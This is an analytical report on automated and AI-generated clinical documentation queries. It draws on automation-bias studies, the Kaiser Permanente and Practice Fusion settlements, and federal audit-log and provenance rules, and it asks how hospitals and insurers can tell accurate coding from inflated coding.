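| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These radiologists could see the whole image and nobody penalised them for disagreeing, so they met most of the conditions for an independent check. But when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group got more than half the cases wrong.

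The results don't transfer directly to queries, because the AI was simulated and the readers had never met the patients. A doctor who watched the pneumonia patient chat comfortably has a stronger reason to reject "acute respiratory failure" than a radiologist has to reject a neighbouring grade on a scale. The results apply most closely to borderline patients, for whom the choice between "low oxygen" and "respiratory failure" is also a matter of degree. Like the opening run of correct suggestions, a week of correct suggestions about low potassium may lead doctors to trust a tool more than they should on respiratory failure.

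Other experiments show an effect in the same direction. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely, while wrong advice made participants less accurate than they were without help. The tenfold figure probably refers to odds, since accuracy can't rise tenfold unless it starts at 10% or less. The review also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when an answer is hard to verify. Teaching hospitals often send queries first to residents, who may be the least likely to catch an error.

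*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study, found a similar pattern with real language models. The models' lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased answers markedly reduced the benefit. Having the models reason at greater length didn't restore it.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that giving reasons for an AI recommendation does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in a wrong answer. This casts doubt on the assumption behind the rules on query wording, that listing the evidence helps the provider judge the suggestion. Even a list of accurate findings can make a weak diagnosis look well supported.

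Doctors don't always follow AI advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 randomised simulation, found signs of overreliance among its participants. But it also cites an earlier randomised study in which GPT-4 did well on its own, yet access to it did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Those physicians evidently failed to use some good advice. One possible reason is that they had to consult the chatbot and interpret its reply, whereas a query gives the doctor a finished diagnosis to decide on.

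Automation bias also affects what clinicians overlook. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt. A doctor who expects a query whenever a note needs attention may stop rereading diagnoses that haven't been queried. With a one-sided tool, those include every unsupported diagnosis already in the chart.

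Trials in working clinics are a better guide to practice, but the ones described earlier don't show how often clinicians accept a wrong suggestion. The primary-care trial is good evidence that prompts can make records more accurate, but clinicians may still have accepted some wrong suggestions despite the favourable average result. Its tool was also built to support care rather than coding. The AutoDx studies mainly counted queries rather than errors.

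A direct test would count how many queries providers accepted among those that independent reviewers had judged to be wrong. Deliberately sending false suggestions about real patients would be hard to justify, but a hospital could have reviewers grade a random sample of its ordinary queries without seeing the providers' answers.

### The Kaiser Permanente case

The most detailed public account of query answering under pressure comes from a fraud case. Kaiser Permanente combines a health insurer, which sells Medicare Advantage plans, with medical groups whose doctors treat its members. On 14 January 2026, five Kaiser affiliates agreed to pay $556 million to settle allegations that they had pressed doctors to add diagnoses to the records of past visits between 2009 and 2018. The Department of Justice's press release, *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*,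 states that there has been no determination of liability. A summary by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Settle Medicare Risk Adjustment Fraud Case for $556 Million*, calls it the largest settlement over Medicare Advantage risk adjustment to date.

The details below are allegations from the Department of Justice's *United States' Amended Complaint-in-Intervention* (2022). The complaint quotes many internal emails and training documents, but the government's lawyers chose the quotations, and because of the settlement, no trial will test the allegations.

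According to the complaint, Kaiser's algorithms searched patients' charts in two ways. "Data mining" used key words, laboratory results and medicines to look for conditions that no doctor had ever diagnosed in the patient. "Refresh" looked for diagnoses from the past few years, typically three, that no doctor had recorded again in the current year. Both covered only patients and diagnoses that could bring in a risk-adjustment payment. When two auditors discussed mining for a condition linked to a cancer with a high death rate, a manager replied that the strategy was to explore only conditions in the payment models.

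If the doctor didn't record the diagnosis at the visit, Kaiser sent a query asking for an addendum to the visit note. The Department of Justice counts roughly half a million diagnoses that doctors added this way over the ten years, worth about $1 billion to Kaiser.

#### What the doctors knew

Many of the queries arrived long after the visit. Doctors added more than 150,000 of the diagnoses over 90 days later, and more than 6,000 over a year later. The delays grew as annual targets came due, in a year-end rush that some employees called the "dash for cash". Visits more than 90 days old accounted for 13% of the diagnoses that doctors added in January and over 50% in December.

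In one example, a Colorado doctor saw a patient for a physical and recorded several conditions, but not emphysema. Six days later the doctor received a query that cited a five-year-old scan showing "minimal emphysema". The doctor added the diagnosis the same day, copying the query's wording, and Kaiser received $2,813.76. In another example, an orthopaedic physician assistant who had seen an obese patient about knee pain added malnutrition to the note. Kaiser didn't tell the physician assistant that it had asked the same question of the patient's primary care physician, who had documented that the patient was not malnourished.

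Kaiser also supplied the sentence doctors used to state that they had reviewed the note and recalled the encounter. Doctors inserted it by typing a short code into the record system, so its presence is poor evidence that they remembered the encounter.

#### How long they had, and what refusing cost

The Colorado medical group's director of coding told supervisors that doctors should spend no more than a minute on each query, and claimed to manage two a minute. That pace leaves a doctor hardly any time to check the chart after reading the query.

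In Northern California, a doctor who accepted a mined diagnosis generally had nothing more to do, but one who declined had to file a "stop prompt", a written justification that went through several levels of review, including one by a supervising physician. None of the reviewers had seen the patient. When one facility wanted to stop reviewing every refusal, a manager objected that doctors would be "less likely to go to the trouble" of recording the diagnosis if they knew nobody was checking.

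One facility also offered a bonus to doctors who addressed more than 90% of their mined diagnoses, with further payments above 98%. The Northern California group set a goal of refreshing 99% of the old diagnoses on its lists and reached 99.2% in 2012. That is the closest figure in the complaint to an acceptance rate for automated suggestions, though it includes diagnoses that doctors recorded during visits as well as later addenda. According to internal messages, staff kept using leading wording because refresh rates would fall without it.

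Doctors found errors. One reported that a patient had never had the angina suggested by the prompt, and another that almost all the cancers on the list had been cured. A third complained that the same wrong kidney diagnosis came back every year. So doctors often knew enough to catch the mistakes, but the process made reporting them slow and sometimes useless. According to an internal document, some clinicians also refreshed diagnoses without properly reviewing the record.

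#### Where the evidence came from

Kaiser's campaign on aortic atherosclerosis, a hardening of the wall of the body's main artery, created evidence as well as selecting it. The Northern California group first told radiologists to report any calcium they saw in the aorta, regardless of its significance, and to describe it as atherosclerosis. Its software then searched the reports for those words, and doctors received queries that cited the reports. A doctor who checked the chart would have found a radiologist's statement supporting the diagnosis, but the campaign had produced that statement.

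Northern California doctors added this diagnosis by addendum 44 times in 2009, 67 times in 2010 and about 10,500 times in 2012. The proportion of Kaiser's Medicare Advantage patients in California with the diagnosis rose from about 2%, close to the rate in traditional Medicare, to over 40% by 2018. When doctors worried about the extra follow-up, managers ended the rule that automatically enrolled these patients in a programme to prevent heart attacks and strokes.

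In a second campaign, doctors in Northern California received queries about cachexia, a severe wasting syndrome, while Southern California and Colorado had no such initiative. Doctors in Northern California added cachexia by addendum over 120 times more often than doctors in those two regions. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the queries, because the campaign combined them with targets and financial incentives.

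Many of the patients with an atherosclerosis diagnosis probably had some hardening of the aorta. One Kaiser doctor called it "nearly ubiquitous" at their age and clinically unimportant. But Medicare's rules for outpatient visits also required that the condition had affected the patient's care at the visit. In some queries, Kaiser asked doctors only whether the patient had the condition. A doctor could answer "yes" carefully and truthfully and still produce an invalid claim, because the answer didn't confirm that the condition had affected care.

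An internal Kaiser review of more than 27,000 addenda in 2015 found an error rate of about 75%, but it counted an addendum as an error if it broke the rules, whether or not the patient had the condition. A 2016 Kaiser review found a rate of around 60% and identified hundreds of cases in which the visit note contradicted the diagnosis.

#### A query about oxygen

One of the Colorado queries closely resembles the running example. After Medicare removed hypoxia, or low oxygen, from its payment model, the Colorado health plan searched for patients on oxygen and asked their doctors to consider acute or chronic respiratory failure, or obesity hypoventilation syndrome, a breathing disorder in very overweight people. In the query, the plan told doctors that hypoxia was insufficient for "appropriate reimbursement". The physician who helped write the query acknowledged to colleagues that it wasn't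 clear whether patients with hypoxia could count as having acute respiratory failure.

After receiving a query of this kind, one doctor added obesity hypoventilation syndrome to the record of a patient who was 5 feet 9 inches tall and weighed 108 pounds. Anyone who had met the patient or glanced at the weight could have seen that the diagnosis was impossible. A doctor's knowledge of the patient can prevent such errors only if the doctor uses it when answering the query.

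#### What the software did

The scheme predates generative AI, and people did much of the work.

| Step | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Finding diagnoses | Algorithms searched for new and lapsed diagnoses, in some cases by analysing the text of notes | In Colorado, paid physicians also reviewed charts |
| Asking the doctor | The record system flagged diagnoses that affected payment, and produced lists | Auditors and trainers sent messages and held "coding parties" |
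| Recording the answer | One click moved a flagged diagnosis into the visit record, and short codes inserted stock sentences | The doctor accepted or declined |
| Applying pressure | Programs showed doctors their progress towards targets | Managers set the targets and bonuses, and reviewers examined refusals |

The automated part was mainly the selection of questions, which gives a tool its indirect write access. The algorithms often ignored contrary evidence, such as weight loss since an earlier reading, or ran before the visit and so missed what happened there. A current tool that reads the latest notes could avoid some of these errors, but it could also send far more queries.

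The clearest figures on acceptance come from queries written by people rather than AI. In 2014, chart reviewers in Colorado sent 10,900 queries, which led to 9,432 addenda. This acceptance rate of 87% was well within the normal range in the ACDIS survey, so it would not have revealed a problem on its own. Kaiser later concluded that it had to withdraw all the diagnoses from this review programme, and deleted more than 10,000 that it had submitted to Medicare.

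#### Kaiser's response

Kaiser denied the allegations throughout. In October 2022, it described its practices as good-faith interpretations of "sometimes vague and incomplete guidance" and pointed to nearly a decade of strong results in Medicare's audits of its diagnoses (Kaiser Permanente, 2022). It admitted no wrongdoing in the settlement. KFF Health News' *Kaiser Permanente To Pay $556 Million in Record Medicare Advantage Fraud Settlement* reports that Kaiser said it had settled to avoid the delay, uncertainty and cost of further litigation. Kaiser told MedCity News (2026) that the case concerned a dispute over how to interpret the documentation requirements, not the quality of care.

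The defence is somewhat persuasive for conditions such as aortic atherosclerosis, where the dispute was largely over whether a real finding belonged on the claim. It doesn't explain a diagnosis of malnutrition in an obese patient or an obesity disorder in a very thin one. The legal outcome matters less to the question of independence than how Kaiser set up the query process. If the government's account is broadly right, Kaiser still had a clinician decide every query but removed most of the reasons to trust that decision.

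### When the clinician doesn't know who designed the prompt

Kaiser's doctors at least knew who was querying them. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company that sold electronic record software, let a drug maker shape an alert that doctors saw while treating patients. The case concerned prescriptions, not diagnoses or billing codes, but it bears on whether a clinician's agreement means much when the clinician doesn't know whose interests a prompt serves.

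The Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million to Resolve Criminal and Civil Investigations* reports that Practice Fusion admitted in January 2020 that it had asked an opioid company for nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain. The opioid company's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. Both companies expected the alert to increase prescriptions of extended-release opioids, and Practice Fusion had promoted it as a good investment. Pain News Network's *Healthcare Technology Vendor Took Kickbacks to Promote Rx Opioids*, citing Reuters, identifies the opioid company as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, and reports prosecutors' figure of 230 million alerts between 2016 and 2019.

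Practice Fusion paid about $26 million in criminal fines and forfeited proceeds under an agreement that deferred its prosecution. The rest of the $145 million settled civil claims, including allegations about 13 other sponsored alerts, without a determination of liability. In those claims, the Department of Justice alleged that drug companies helped choose the medical guidelines behind the alerts, set the criteria for when they appeared, and in some cases wrote the text. A hospital or vendor makes similar choices when it configures a query tool.

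A doctor who saw the pain alert knew the patient and could ignore the advice. Nothing in the government's account suggests that anyone punished doctors who did. But the doctor had no reason to be suspicious. Advice to consider a long-acting opioid deserves less weight if it comes from the company that sells the drug, and doctors who took the alert for neutral guidance didn't know to discount it. When they agreed to a prescription for one patient, they weren't agreeing to let a marketing department decide when opioids came up.

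The case doesn't show how much the alert changed prescribing. The government reports that doctors wrote "numerous prescriptions" after seeing sponsored alerts, but some of those patients would have received the same drugs anyway. The crime was taking the payment, whether or not the alert changed what doctors prescribed.

A hospital may lawfully seek payment for the illnesses it treats, and most doctors know that documentation queries can affect that payment. But they may not know that a vendor's software ranks queries by financial impact, or which of the day's five queries is worth $5,000. The ban on mentioning payment in a query makes this harder to find out, because it also hides the sender's motive. A hospital could keep payment out of individual queries and still tell its doctors in advance how the software selects queries and who set its criteria.

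Practice Fusion's agreement with prosecutors required an independent organisation to approve any sponsored alert before doctors saw it. The ACDIS and AHIMA brief does not require such outside approval for query software.

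## What audit logs show about who wrote a diagnosis

An insurer or auditor who doubts a diagnosis may check where it came from in the audit log, the record system's list of which user account viewed, entered, changed or signed what, and when. For the pneumonia patient, the log would show that the doctor's account added "acute hypoxic respiratory failure" to the admission note and then signed it. The same entries could appear if the doctor had thought of the diagnosis without a prompt.

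### Four meanings of "who wrote it"

"Who wrote this diagnosis?" can mean who entered the text, who signed it, who is accountable for it, or what caused it to be there. In a handwritten chart, the answer to all four was usually the same doctor. When software prompts the diagnosis, the answers can differ. Suppose a resident sees a prompt about a patient with pneumonia and picks a diagnosis from its list. The software inserts the diagnosis into the note, and the attending physician signs the note that evening.

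The log lists the resident as the person who entered the text because the resident was logged in when it was inserted. The resident may have typed it, or it may have come from dictation, a template, yesterday's note or an AI draft. Some systems also record the method, but the account name is the same in every case.

The attending's signature shows approval of the note as a whole, but it is weaker evidence that the attending considered each diagnosis in it. AHIMA and ACDIS write that a provider's cosignature on a dietitian's or nurse's note "cannot be reliably interpreted as agreement" with the diagnoses it mentions, and they recommend a query instead. A doctor who signs a long AI-drafted note has also approved text they did not write, yet a coder can treat that note as the doctor's own statement.

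Accountability for a diagnosis comes from the law and the hospital's rules, and the audit log only helps to establish whom those rules apply to. The provider is accountable for the diagnosis regardless of who or what suggested it. This makes sense because patients, courts and the next doctor all need a person who can explain it. The log could also name the software without changing the provider's accountability.

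Even a complete audit log, with the prompt at 15:03 and the diagnosis at 15:04, can't show whether the prompt caused the diagnosis, because it doesn't record what the doctor would have written without the prompt. A hospital still needs prompt records to estimate a tool's average effect, because it has to know which patients had prompts to compare them with patients who didn't.

### What federal rules require a log to contain

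The Security Rule under HIPAA, the main federal law on health privacy, includes a one-sentence standard on audit controls. The standard requires organisations to have some means of recording and examining activity in systems that hold electronic patient information, but it does not list the events they must record. Its purpose is to protect patient information, and a typical use of the logs is to catch an employee who has opened a neighbour's chart.

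The Security Rule also covers companies that handle patient information for a hospital, so a vendor of query software has to log activity on its own platform. But the audit standard doesn't explicitly require the vendor to keep the questions its software sent to doctors. A log of who signed in and which patients' files they opened could be enough to comply.

The federal certification programme for record systems, run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), is more specific. It is voluntary for software makers, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* lists three criteria for audit logs: "auditable events and tamper-resistance", "audit report(s)" and "auditing actions on health information". They require software to log actions such as viewing, adding, changing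 and deleting information, along with the time, the patient and the user. The software must also protect the entries from alteration and let staff sort them into a report. Because the criteria concern what users do to the record, they do not clearly cover a suggestion that appears on the screen and changes nothing.

All three criteria also depend on synchronised clocks, as ONC (2024) notes in its guidance on an earlier rule. An auditor can match a vendor's record of a prompt with a hospital's record of a signature one minute later only if the two clocks agree.

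In December 2025 ONC proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 criteria, including all 13 on privacy and security, among them the audit criteria. ONC reasoned that the functions were already widespread or that HIPAA required them anyway, according to the law firm Reed Smith (*HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*). The final rule, HTI-5, came out on 26 October 2026 and cuts only 14 criteria (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). According to an investor newsletter, it keeps every privacy and security requirement (Gayed, 2026, *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*), so the audit criteria should remain.

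The audit criteria don't yet apply to every relevant product. An earlier rule, HTI-1, gave software certified for decision support until January 2028 to meet them, according to a summary by Alabama HIMSS, a chapter of the professional society for health information technology.

When a patient's record moves to another hospital, the audit log normally stays behind, and little information about where each entry came from (its provenance) travels with the record. Certified systems exchange the core data on a federal list called USCDI, and Georgia HIMSS reports that HTI-1 made version 3 of the list compulsory from January 2026. The list's provenance elements are the author's organisation and the time of authorship. AHIMA's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) reports that a proposal to move to version 4 has been withdrawn.

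For the pneumonia patient, a receiving hospital could learn from these elements which hospital the entry came from and when. The note would also have the doctor's name on it. Later versions of USCDI add elements for the author and the author's role, but these would identify the same doctor and would not include the prompt.

### Less information about the tools themselves

Federal rules have also required some disclosure about the software that makes suggestions. Since January 2025, developers of certified record systems that offer a predictive tool have had to give users 31 "source attributes", often called a model card. These include who built and paid for the tool, what data it learned from, how well it performs and how its developer monitors it, according to Nonalgorithmic's essay *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Developers have also had to apply risk management to these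 tools. HTI-5 removes both requirements on 28 December 2026.

A query tool's need for a model card depended on how it worked and who supplied it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) quotes a definition of predictive decision support that covers models which "derive relationships from training or example data" and use them to produce outputs such as recommendations. AutoDx, the University of Chicago tool, uses hand-written rules and so falls outside that definition. A language model that recommends a diagnosis seems to fall inside it. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the duty applied to tools supplied as part of certified software. A hospital that bought a separate query product might therefore never have received a card for it.

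ONC gave three reasons for dropping the cards: clinicians rarely opened them during care, compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and federal nondiscrimination rules. The government puts the savings from the whole rule at $1.55 billion. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and some commenters pointed out that the cards' real readers were the hospital teams who buy and oversee software. ONC is probably right about doctors on a ward, but the objectors have the better argument about query tools, because a CDI or compliance leader who has to vet the product would want to study the model's training data, even if a doctor with a minute to answer a prompt won't.

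A model card describes a product in general, so it could not have shown which prompt the pneumonia patient's doctor saw. But if a log recorded which version of a model generated the prompt, the card for that version could help explain why the model favoured respiratory failure. From 28 December, hospitals will have to obtain that information through their contracts.

In the HTI-5 final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC also writes that it wants future certification to prioritise interfaces that "move beyond read-only interactions", which could give software more direct access to the record. In an audit log, indirect write access is harder to trace than direct write access. A program that filed a diagnosis under its own account would appear in the log by name, but one that prompted a doctor to file the same diagnosis may not appear at all, because only the doctor's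 account changes the record.

### Five events and where their records are

The table follows the pneumonia patient's diagnosis from the prompt to the claim. The times are invented, and the locations are typical but vary by product and hospital.

| Event | Where a record may exist | Who can usually read it | Does it travel with the chart? | Does it travel with the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 15:02: software generates the prompt | Vendor's platform, or a database within the record system | Vendor; hospital IT and CDI staff if the product and contract allow | No | No |
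| 15:03: the prompt appears in the draft note | Alert history in the record system, or the vendor's platform | Hospital IT and CDI managers | No | No |
| 15:04: the doctor picks "acute hypoxic respiratory failure" | Query system for the answer; the note for the resulting text | CDI staff for the answer; anyone treating the patient for the text | The text does; the prompt and answer do only if the hospital keeps them in the health record | No |
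| 15:20: the doctor signs the note | The note and the audit log | Anyone treating the patient for the signature; privacy and security staff for the log | The signature does; the log doesn't | No |
| 9 March: a coder assigns J96.01, the code for acute respiratory failure with low oxygen | Coding and billing systems | Coders, billing staff and the insurer | Sometimes | Yes, with the present-on-admission flag |

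An insurer starts with the claim, in the last row. The claim contains the code, the flag and the attending physician's name, but it has no standard field for how the diagnosis entered the chart. If the insurer asks for the chart, it gets the signed note and perhaps the query. To find out what else the software showed the doctor, or how many times, it would need the records in the first two rows, which may belong to a company it has no contract with.

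The hospital can see more, but it may still have to combine records from several systems. Its privacy office uses the audit log, CDI managers use the query system, and the billing department uses the coding software. If these systems don't share an identifier for the query, an analyst has to match records by patient and time. This works well enough when one prompt precedes one diagnosis, but badly if the doctor saw four prompts in ten minutes, or dismissed a prompt on Monday and wrote the diagnosis on Wednesday.

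### What hospitals must keep under the query rules

The AHIMA and ACDIS practice brief requires hospitals to keep every query, which should prevent the worst gaps. A hospital must keep each query either permanently in the patient's health record or in its business record (files it keeps for its own operations, outside the patient's chart), where staff can still find it. The brief specifies "actual queries", which suggests that the hospital must keep the question as the provider received it, not just a note that a query went out. How long it must keep them depends on state regulations and its own policies.

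The brief allows a hospital to keep queries in either the health record or the business record. If the hospital keeps them in the health record, a reader can find the question, the findings it listed, the options and the answer. If it keeps them in the business record, the provider has to write the answer into a note or an addendum, and the query stays in a separate file. The pneumonia patient's chart then contains "acute hypoxic respiratory failure" above the doctor's signature and no record of the query.

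AHIMA and ACDIS require spoken queries to be documented in detail, because a conversation leaves no record unless someone writes it down. The record must include the date, time and people involved, the clinical indicators and their sources, the question, any answer options and the provider's reply. Chat and other messages also count as "verbal" queries. Hospitals decide where to keep these records, which are meant to be "discoverable to other departments and external agencies".

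The brief gives no such list for automated queries, presumably because a written query already contains most of these items. But the brief also allows a prompt to link to its clinical indicators instead of including them, so a saved copy of the pneumonia patient's prompt might contain the question and the options but not the normal breathing rate. If the link opens a live view of the chart, the hospital may be unable to reconstruct what the doctor would have seen at 15:03.

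It is also unclear how many hospitals apply the retention rule to prompts that doctors ignore. The better reading is the literal one, that the rule covers them, because it applies to all queries and these prompts meet the brief's definition of a query wherever they appear. But the brief's advice on retention policies separately mentions "automated prompts, and documentation nudges outside of the formal query workflow", and a hospital could take that phrase to mean that some prompts need only a policy of their own.

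Patients can face the same split. HIPAA gives them a right to the records a hospital uses to make decisions about them, and Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reports that a new federal rule sets a 15-day deadline for providing access. The shorter deadline doesn't settle whether hospitals have to include queries. The brief leaves hospitals to decide that with their records departments when they release a chart. A hospital's decision to call a query a business record may not be legally final, but a patient who doesn't know the query exists is unlikely to ask for it.

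### Evidence that the records often exist

Prompts can leave a trace. The AutoDx researchers reported that 93.5% of admissions to one unit had at least one note written with the tool, so some system must have recorded its use. For its more complex diagnoses, AutoDx also stores the doctor's choice as data. In the Practice Fusion case, prosecutors put the number of pain alerts at 230 million, so a record of the alerts survived in some form.

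These examples also suggest that this information comes out through people with special access. The Chicago researchers were studying their own hospital's tool, and the prosecutors had legal powers to obtain documents. In the Kaiser case, the government could count addenda and measure how long after each visit doctors wrote them. But its account of why they wrote them relies heavily on internal emails and training documents, which an insurer reviewing one chart would not see.

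Audit logs have a similar limitation in research. Health services researchers have used them mainly to measure how clinicians spend their time, for example on notes after working hours, and the timestamps suit that purpose well. Timestamps can show that a doctor spent 40 seconds in a note after a prompt appeared, but not whether the doctor was checking the breathing rate or reading something else.

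The audit trail is often split between systems, and outsiders may find it hard to obtain. In some hospitals it may be incomplete, particularly for prompts that nobody answered. An audit log with only the doctor's name in it is weak evidence that no software was involved.

### Linking queries to codes

The simplest fix would be to give every query an identifier and store it with the answer, the text in the note and any code that relies on that answer. A coder who assigned J96.01 based on the pneumonia patient's answer would record the query's identifier in the coding system. The identifier must be neutral wherever the provider can see it, because AHIMA and ACDIS apply their ban on influencing language to tracking numbers as well as titles.

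The benefit of linked identifiers is clearest when a tool has made errors. Suppose a hospital discovers in June that its tool has been leaving normal breathing rates out of respiratory prompts since March. With linked identifiers, it could list every stay in which a coder relied on one of those prompts and ask reviewers to check them. Without the identifiers, it would have to search every chart that mentions respiratory failure and guess which ones the tool had influenced. Under the brief, hospitals should have a process for noncompliant queries that providers have already answered, including amending the record where appropriate. That process is much easier to carry out if the hospital can find the affected codes.

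A link wouldn't prove that the query caused the code, so a count of linked codes would be only a rough guide to the tool's influence.

Hospitals also have a financial reason to avoid the link. Federal law requires them to return Medicare overpayments they identify, and a list of codes that rest on faulty prompts would make overpayments easier to identify. Insurers might ask for the same list and challenge every diagnosis on it. The brief's statement that a flawed query is not sufficient grounds for denial offers some protection, but insurers don't have to follow it. These risks might deter hospitals from adopting the link voluntarily, but they are a poor argument against it, since a correct payment doesn't depend on hiding its origin.

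### Keeping ignored prompts, model versions and options

A hospital that keeps records of only the answered prompts can greatly overestimate how often doctors accept them. Suppose the software shows 1,000 prompts, and doctors accept 300, decline 100 and close 600 without answering. The acceptance rate is 75% of answered prompts but only 30% of all prompts. The 600 missing records could also include prompts that reappeared until a doctor gave in, which would matter to an auditor looking for improper pressure.

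Medicare's WISeR programme, which uses AI to help decide whether to authorise treatments in advance, shows the value of recording the software's output separately from the human decision. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that 84% were approved after clinicians reviewed them. The reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests the AI hadn't. A log of final decisions alone would have shown only the 84%. The figures became public through a lawsuit over government records, and a private hospital's query data would be harder to obtain.

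There are serious objections to keeping ignored prompts. If a patient dies after a doctor dismisses a prompt about respiratory failure, the family's lawyers may treat the prompt as a warning, even if it was one of 40 that day and most were wrong. Doctors who fear this may accept doubtful prompts, which would make the record less accurate. A stored prompt also links the patient to a diagnosis the doctor may have rightly rejected, and another program that reads the whole chart could later treat that diagnosis as part of the medical history.

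That last risk is a good reason to keep ignored prompts in the business record, where auditors can find them but clinical software doesn't read them. Keeping them there doesn't remove the legal risk, because lawyers can often obtain business records too. A hospital could reduce the pressure on doctors by sending fewer poor prompts, but it would need the records of ignored prompts to identify the poor ones.

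The stored record should also identify the software version. If the software uses fixed rules, as AutoDx does, the version number and the patient's data may be enough to recreate the prompt. A language model can word each query differently, so the hospital needs to keep the exact text. The items the brief requires for a spoken query would be a reasonable minimum for an automated one. The hospital could also record the model version, the order of the options and whether the doctor opened the link to the evidence. If a tool rewrites a draft after the answer, keeping the text from before and after would help. The researchers in the Amazon simulation of clinician queries had both versions, so they could trace many of the harmful turns to needless rewriting.

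Storage is unlikely to be the main cost. If a hospital with 10,000 stays a year kept 50 prompts per stay at 10 kilobytes each, it would need about 5 gigabytes a year. The larger costs are connecting the vendor's platform to the hospital's systems, protecting another collection of patient data and paying people to examine it. Vendors may also resist disclosing their model versions or ranking rules. Nonalgorithmic suggests writing the former source attributes into purchase contracts and requiring them again with every model update. A large hospital system could probably negotiate this more easily than a small rural hospital.

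### Labelling what AI contributed

A label in the chart would be visible to people who will never see the query system. The technology to add one largely exists. FHIR, the data format ONC plans to build future certification on, has a provenance record that can name several contributors to one entry and give each a role. For the pneumonia patient's diagnosis, that record could list the doctor as the author and the query software as a contributor. HL7, which maintains FHIR, has also worked on guidance for marking data that AI helped produce.

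Deciding what the label should mean is harder. A doctor who picks "acute hypoxic respiratory failure" from a list has made a decision, but the words came from the software. If an ambient scribe drafts a whole note and the doctor rewrites half of it, a single label on the note doesn't show which diagnoses the doctor supplied. Separate labels on each phrase would be more informative, but they could easily disappear when another doctor copies the text into the next day's note. Because 73% of hospitals already use ambient documentation, a general "AI-assisted" label might soon appear on so many notes that readers would stop noticing it.

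A narrower label would be more useful. It would record that the provider added the diagnosis in answer to a query, and include a reference to that query. The label would apply equally to queries from software and from CDI staff, and would avoid the argument over how much editing turns an AI draft into a doctor's own text. A reader who doubted the diagnosis could look up the query.

Claims could also show which diagnoses followed a query. They already carry a present-on-admission flag for each diagnosis, so a second flag is technically plausible. Insurers and researchers could then compare hospitals without requesting charts. But insurers might use the flag as a reason to deny payment, even when a patient's respiratory failure was obvious and the doctor had just forgotten to name it. Hospitals would then have an incentive to add the diagnosis in a way that avoided the flag, such as by having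 an AI include it in the draft note.

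## Telling a more accurate record from an inflated one

Insurance claims don't show which diagnoses followed a query, so insurers and researchers have to judge the effect of query software from totals. They look at coding intensity, the number and severity of the diagnoses hospitals code for equally sick patients. But it is hard to tell whether patients were equally sick, because the main evidence of sickness in claims data is the codes themselves.

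### Three ways to get the same rise

Under-documentation means a patient had a condition and received care for it, but no provider named it in the record. If a query leads the doctor to name it, the new code is accurate and the old record was incomplete.

Accurate specificity means replacing a vague but correct diagnosis with an exact one. A doctor who writes "heart failure" may know from the heart scan that the patient has acute systolic heart failure. The exact term can move the stay to a higher DRG tier, even though the doctor's assessment of the patient hasn't changed.

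An inflated record describes a patient as sicker than they were. The diagnosis may be false, or it may rely on a definition stretched to cover a mild case. Inflation can be unintentional, as when a busy doctor accepts "acute hypoxic respiratory failure" as the coder's name for low oxygen.

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 pneumonia patients a year and codes acute respiratory failure for 200 of them. The next year it turns on a query tool and codes it for 300. The 100 extra patients may all have had respiratory failure that would have gone undocumented the year before. Or they may all have been like the patient in the running example, with a saturation of 88% and a normal breathing rate. The claims would be identical in both cases, and also if the hospital had admitted sicker patients that year.

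Most real increases probably mix true and false entries. In the invented example of one-sided querying, the same tool produced 225 true entries and 60 false ones, and a claims analyst would have seen only 285 new codes. Some entries also can't be clearly classified as true or false, because doctors disagree about how ill a patient must be before low oxygen counts as respiratory failure.

### The Blue Cross study

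In March 2026, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of American health insurers, published *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), an attempt to measure the rise. The researchers analysed hospital claims for privately insured patients from April 2022 to March 2025, leaving out the first quarter of 2022 to limit distortion from COVID-19. They counted only stays in DRGs with severity tiers, and called a stay complex if it had at least one CC or MCC, the secondary diagnoses that raise the tier.

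They then divided the hospitals by how fast the complex share had grown. The share rose by 13 percentage points, from 46.8% to 59.8%, in the fastest-rising tenth of hospitals, and by 4.2 points in the rest.

Wennberg and colleagues examined hospital stays for childbirth to see whether care had changed along with the codes. They tracked acute posthaemorrhagic anaemia (which they call postpartum anemia), a shortage of red blood cells after heavy bleeding. Doctors often treat it with a blood transfusion, which appears in claims. Across all the stays, the diagnosis rose from 6.8% to 9.3%, while transfusions rose from 1.0% to 1.1%. The difference between the two increases was much larger at hospitals where the diagnosis had grown by at least 30%.

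| Share of stays | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complex stays, fastest-rising tenth of hospitals | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| Complex stays, other hospitals | 51.2% | 55.4% |
| Postpartum anaemia, hospitals where it grew fastest | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Transfusions, same hospitals | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Postpartum anaemia, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
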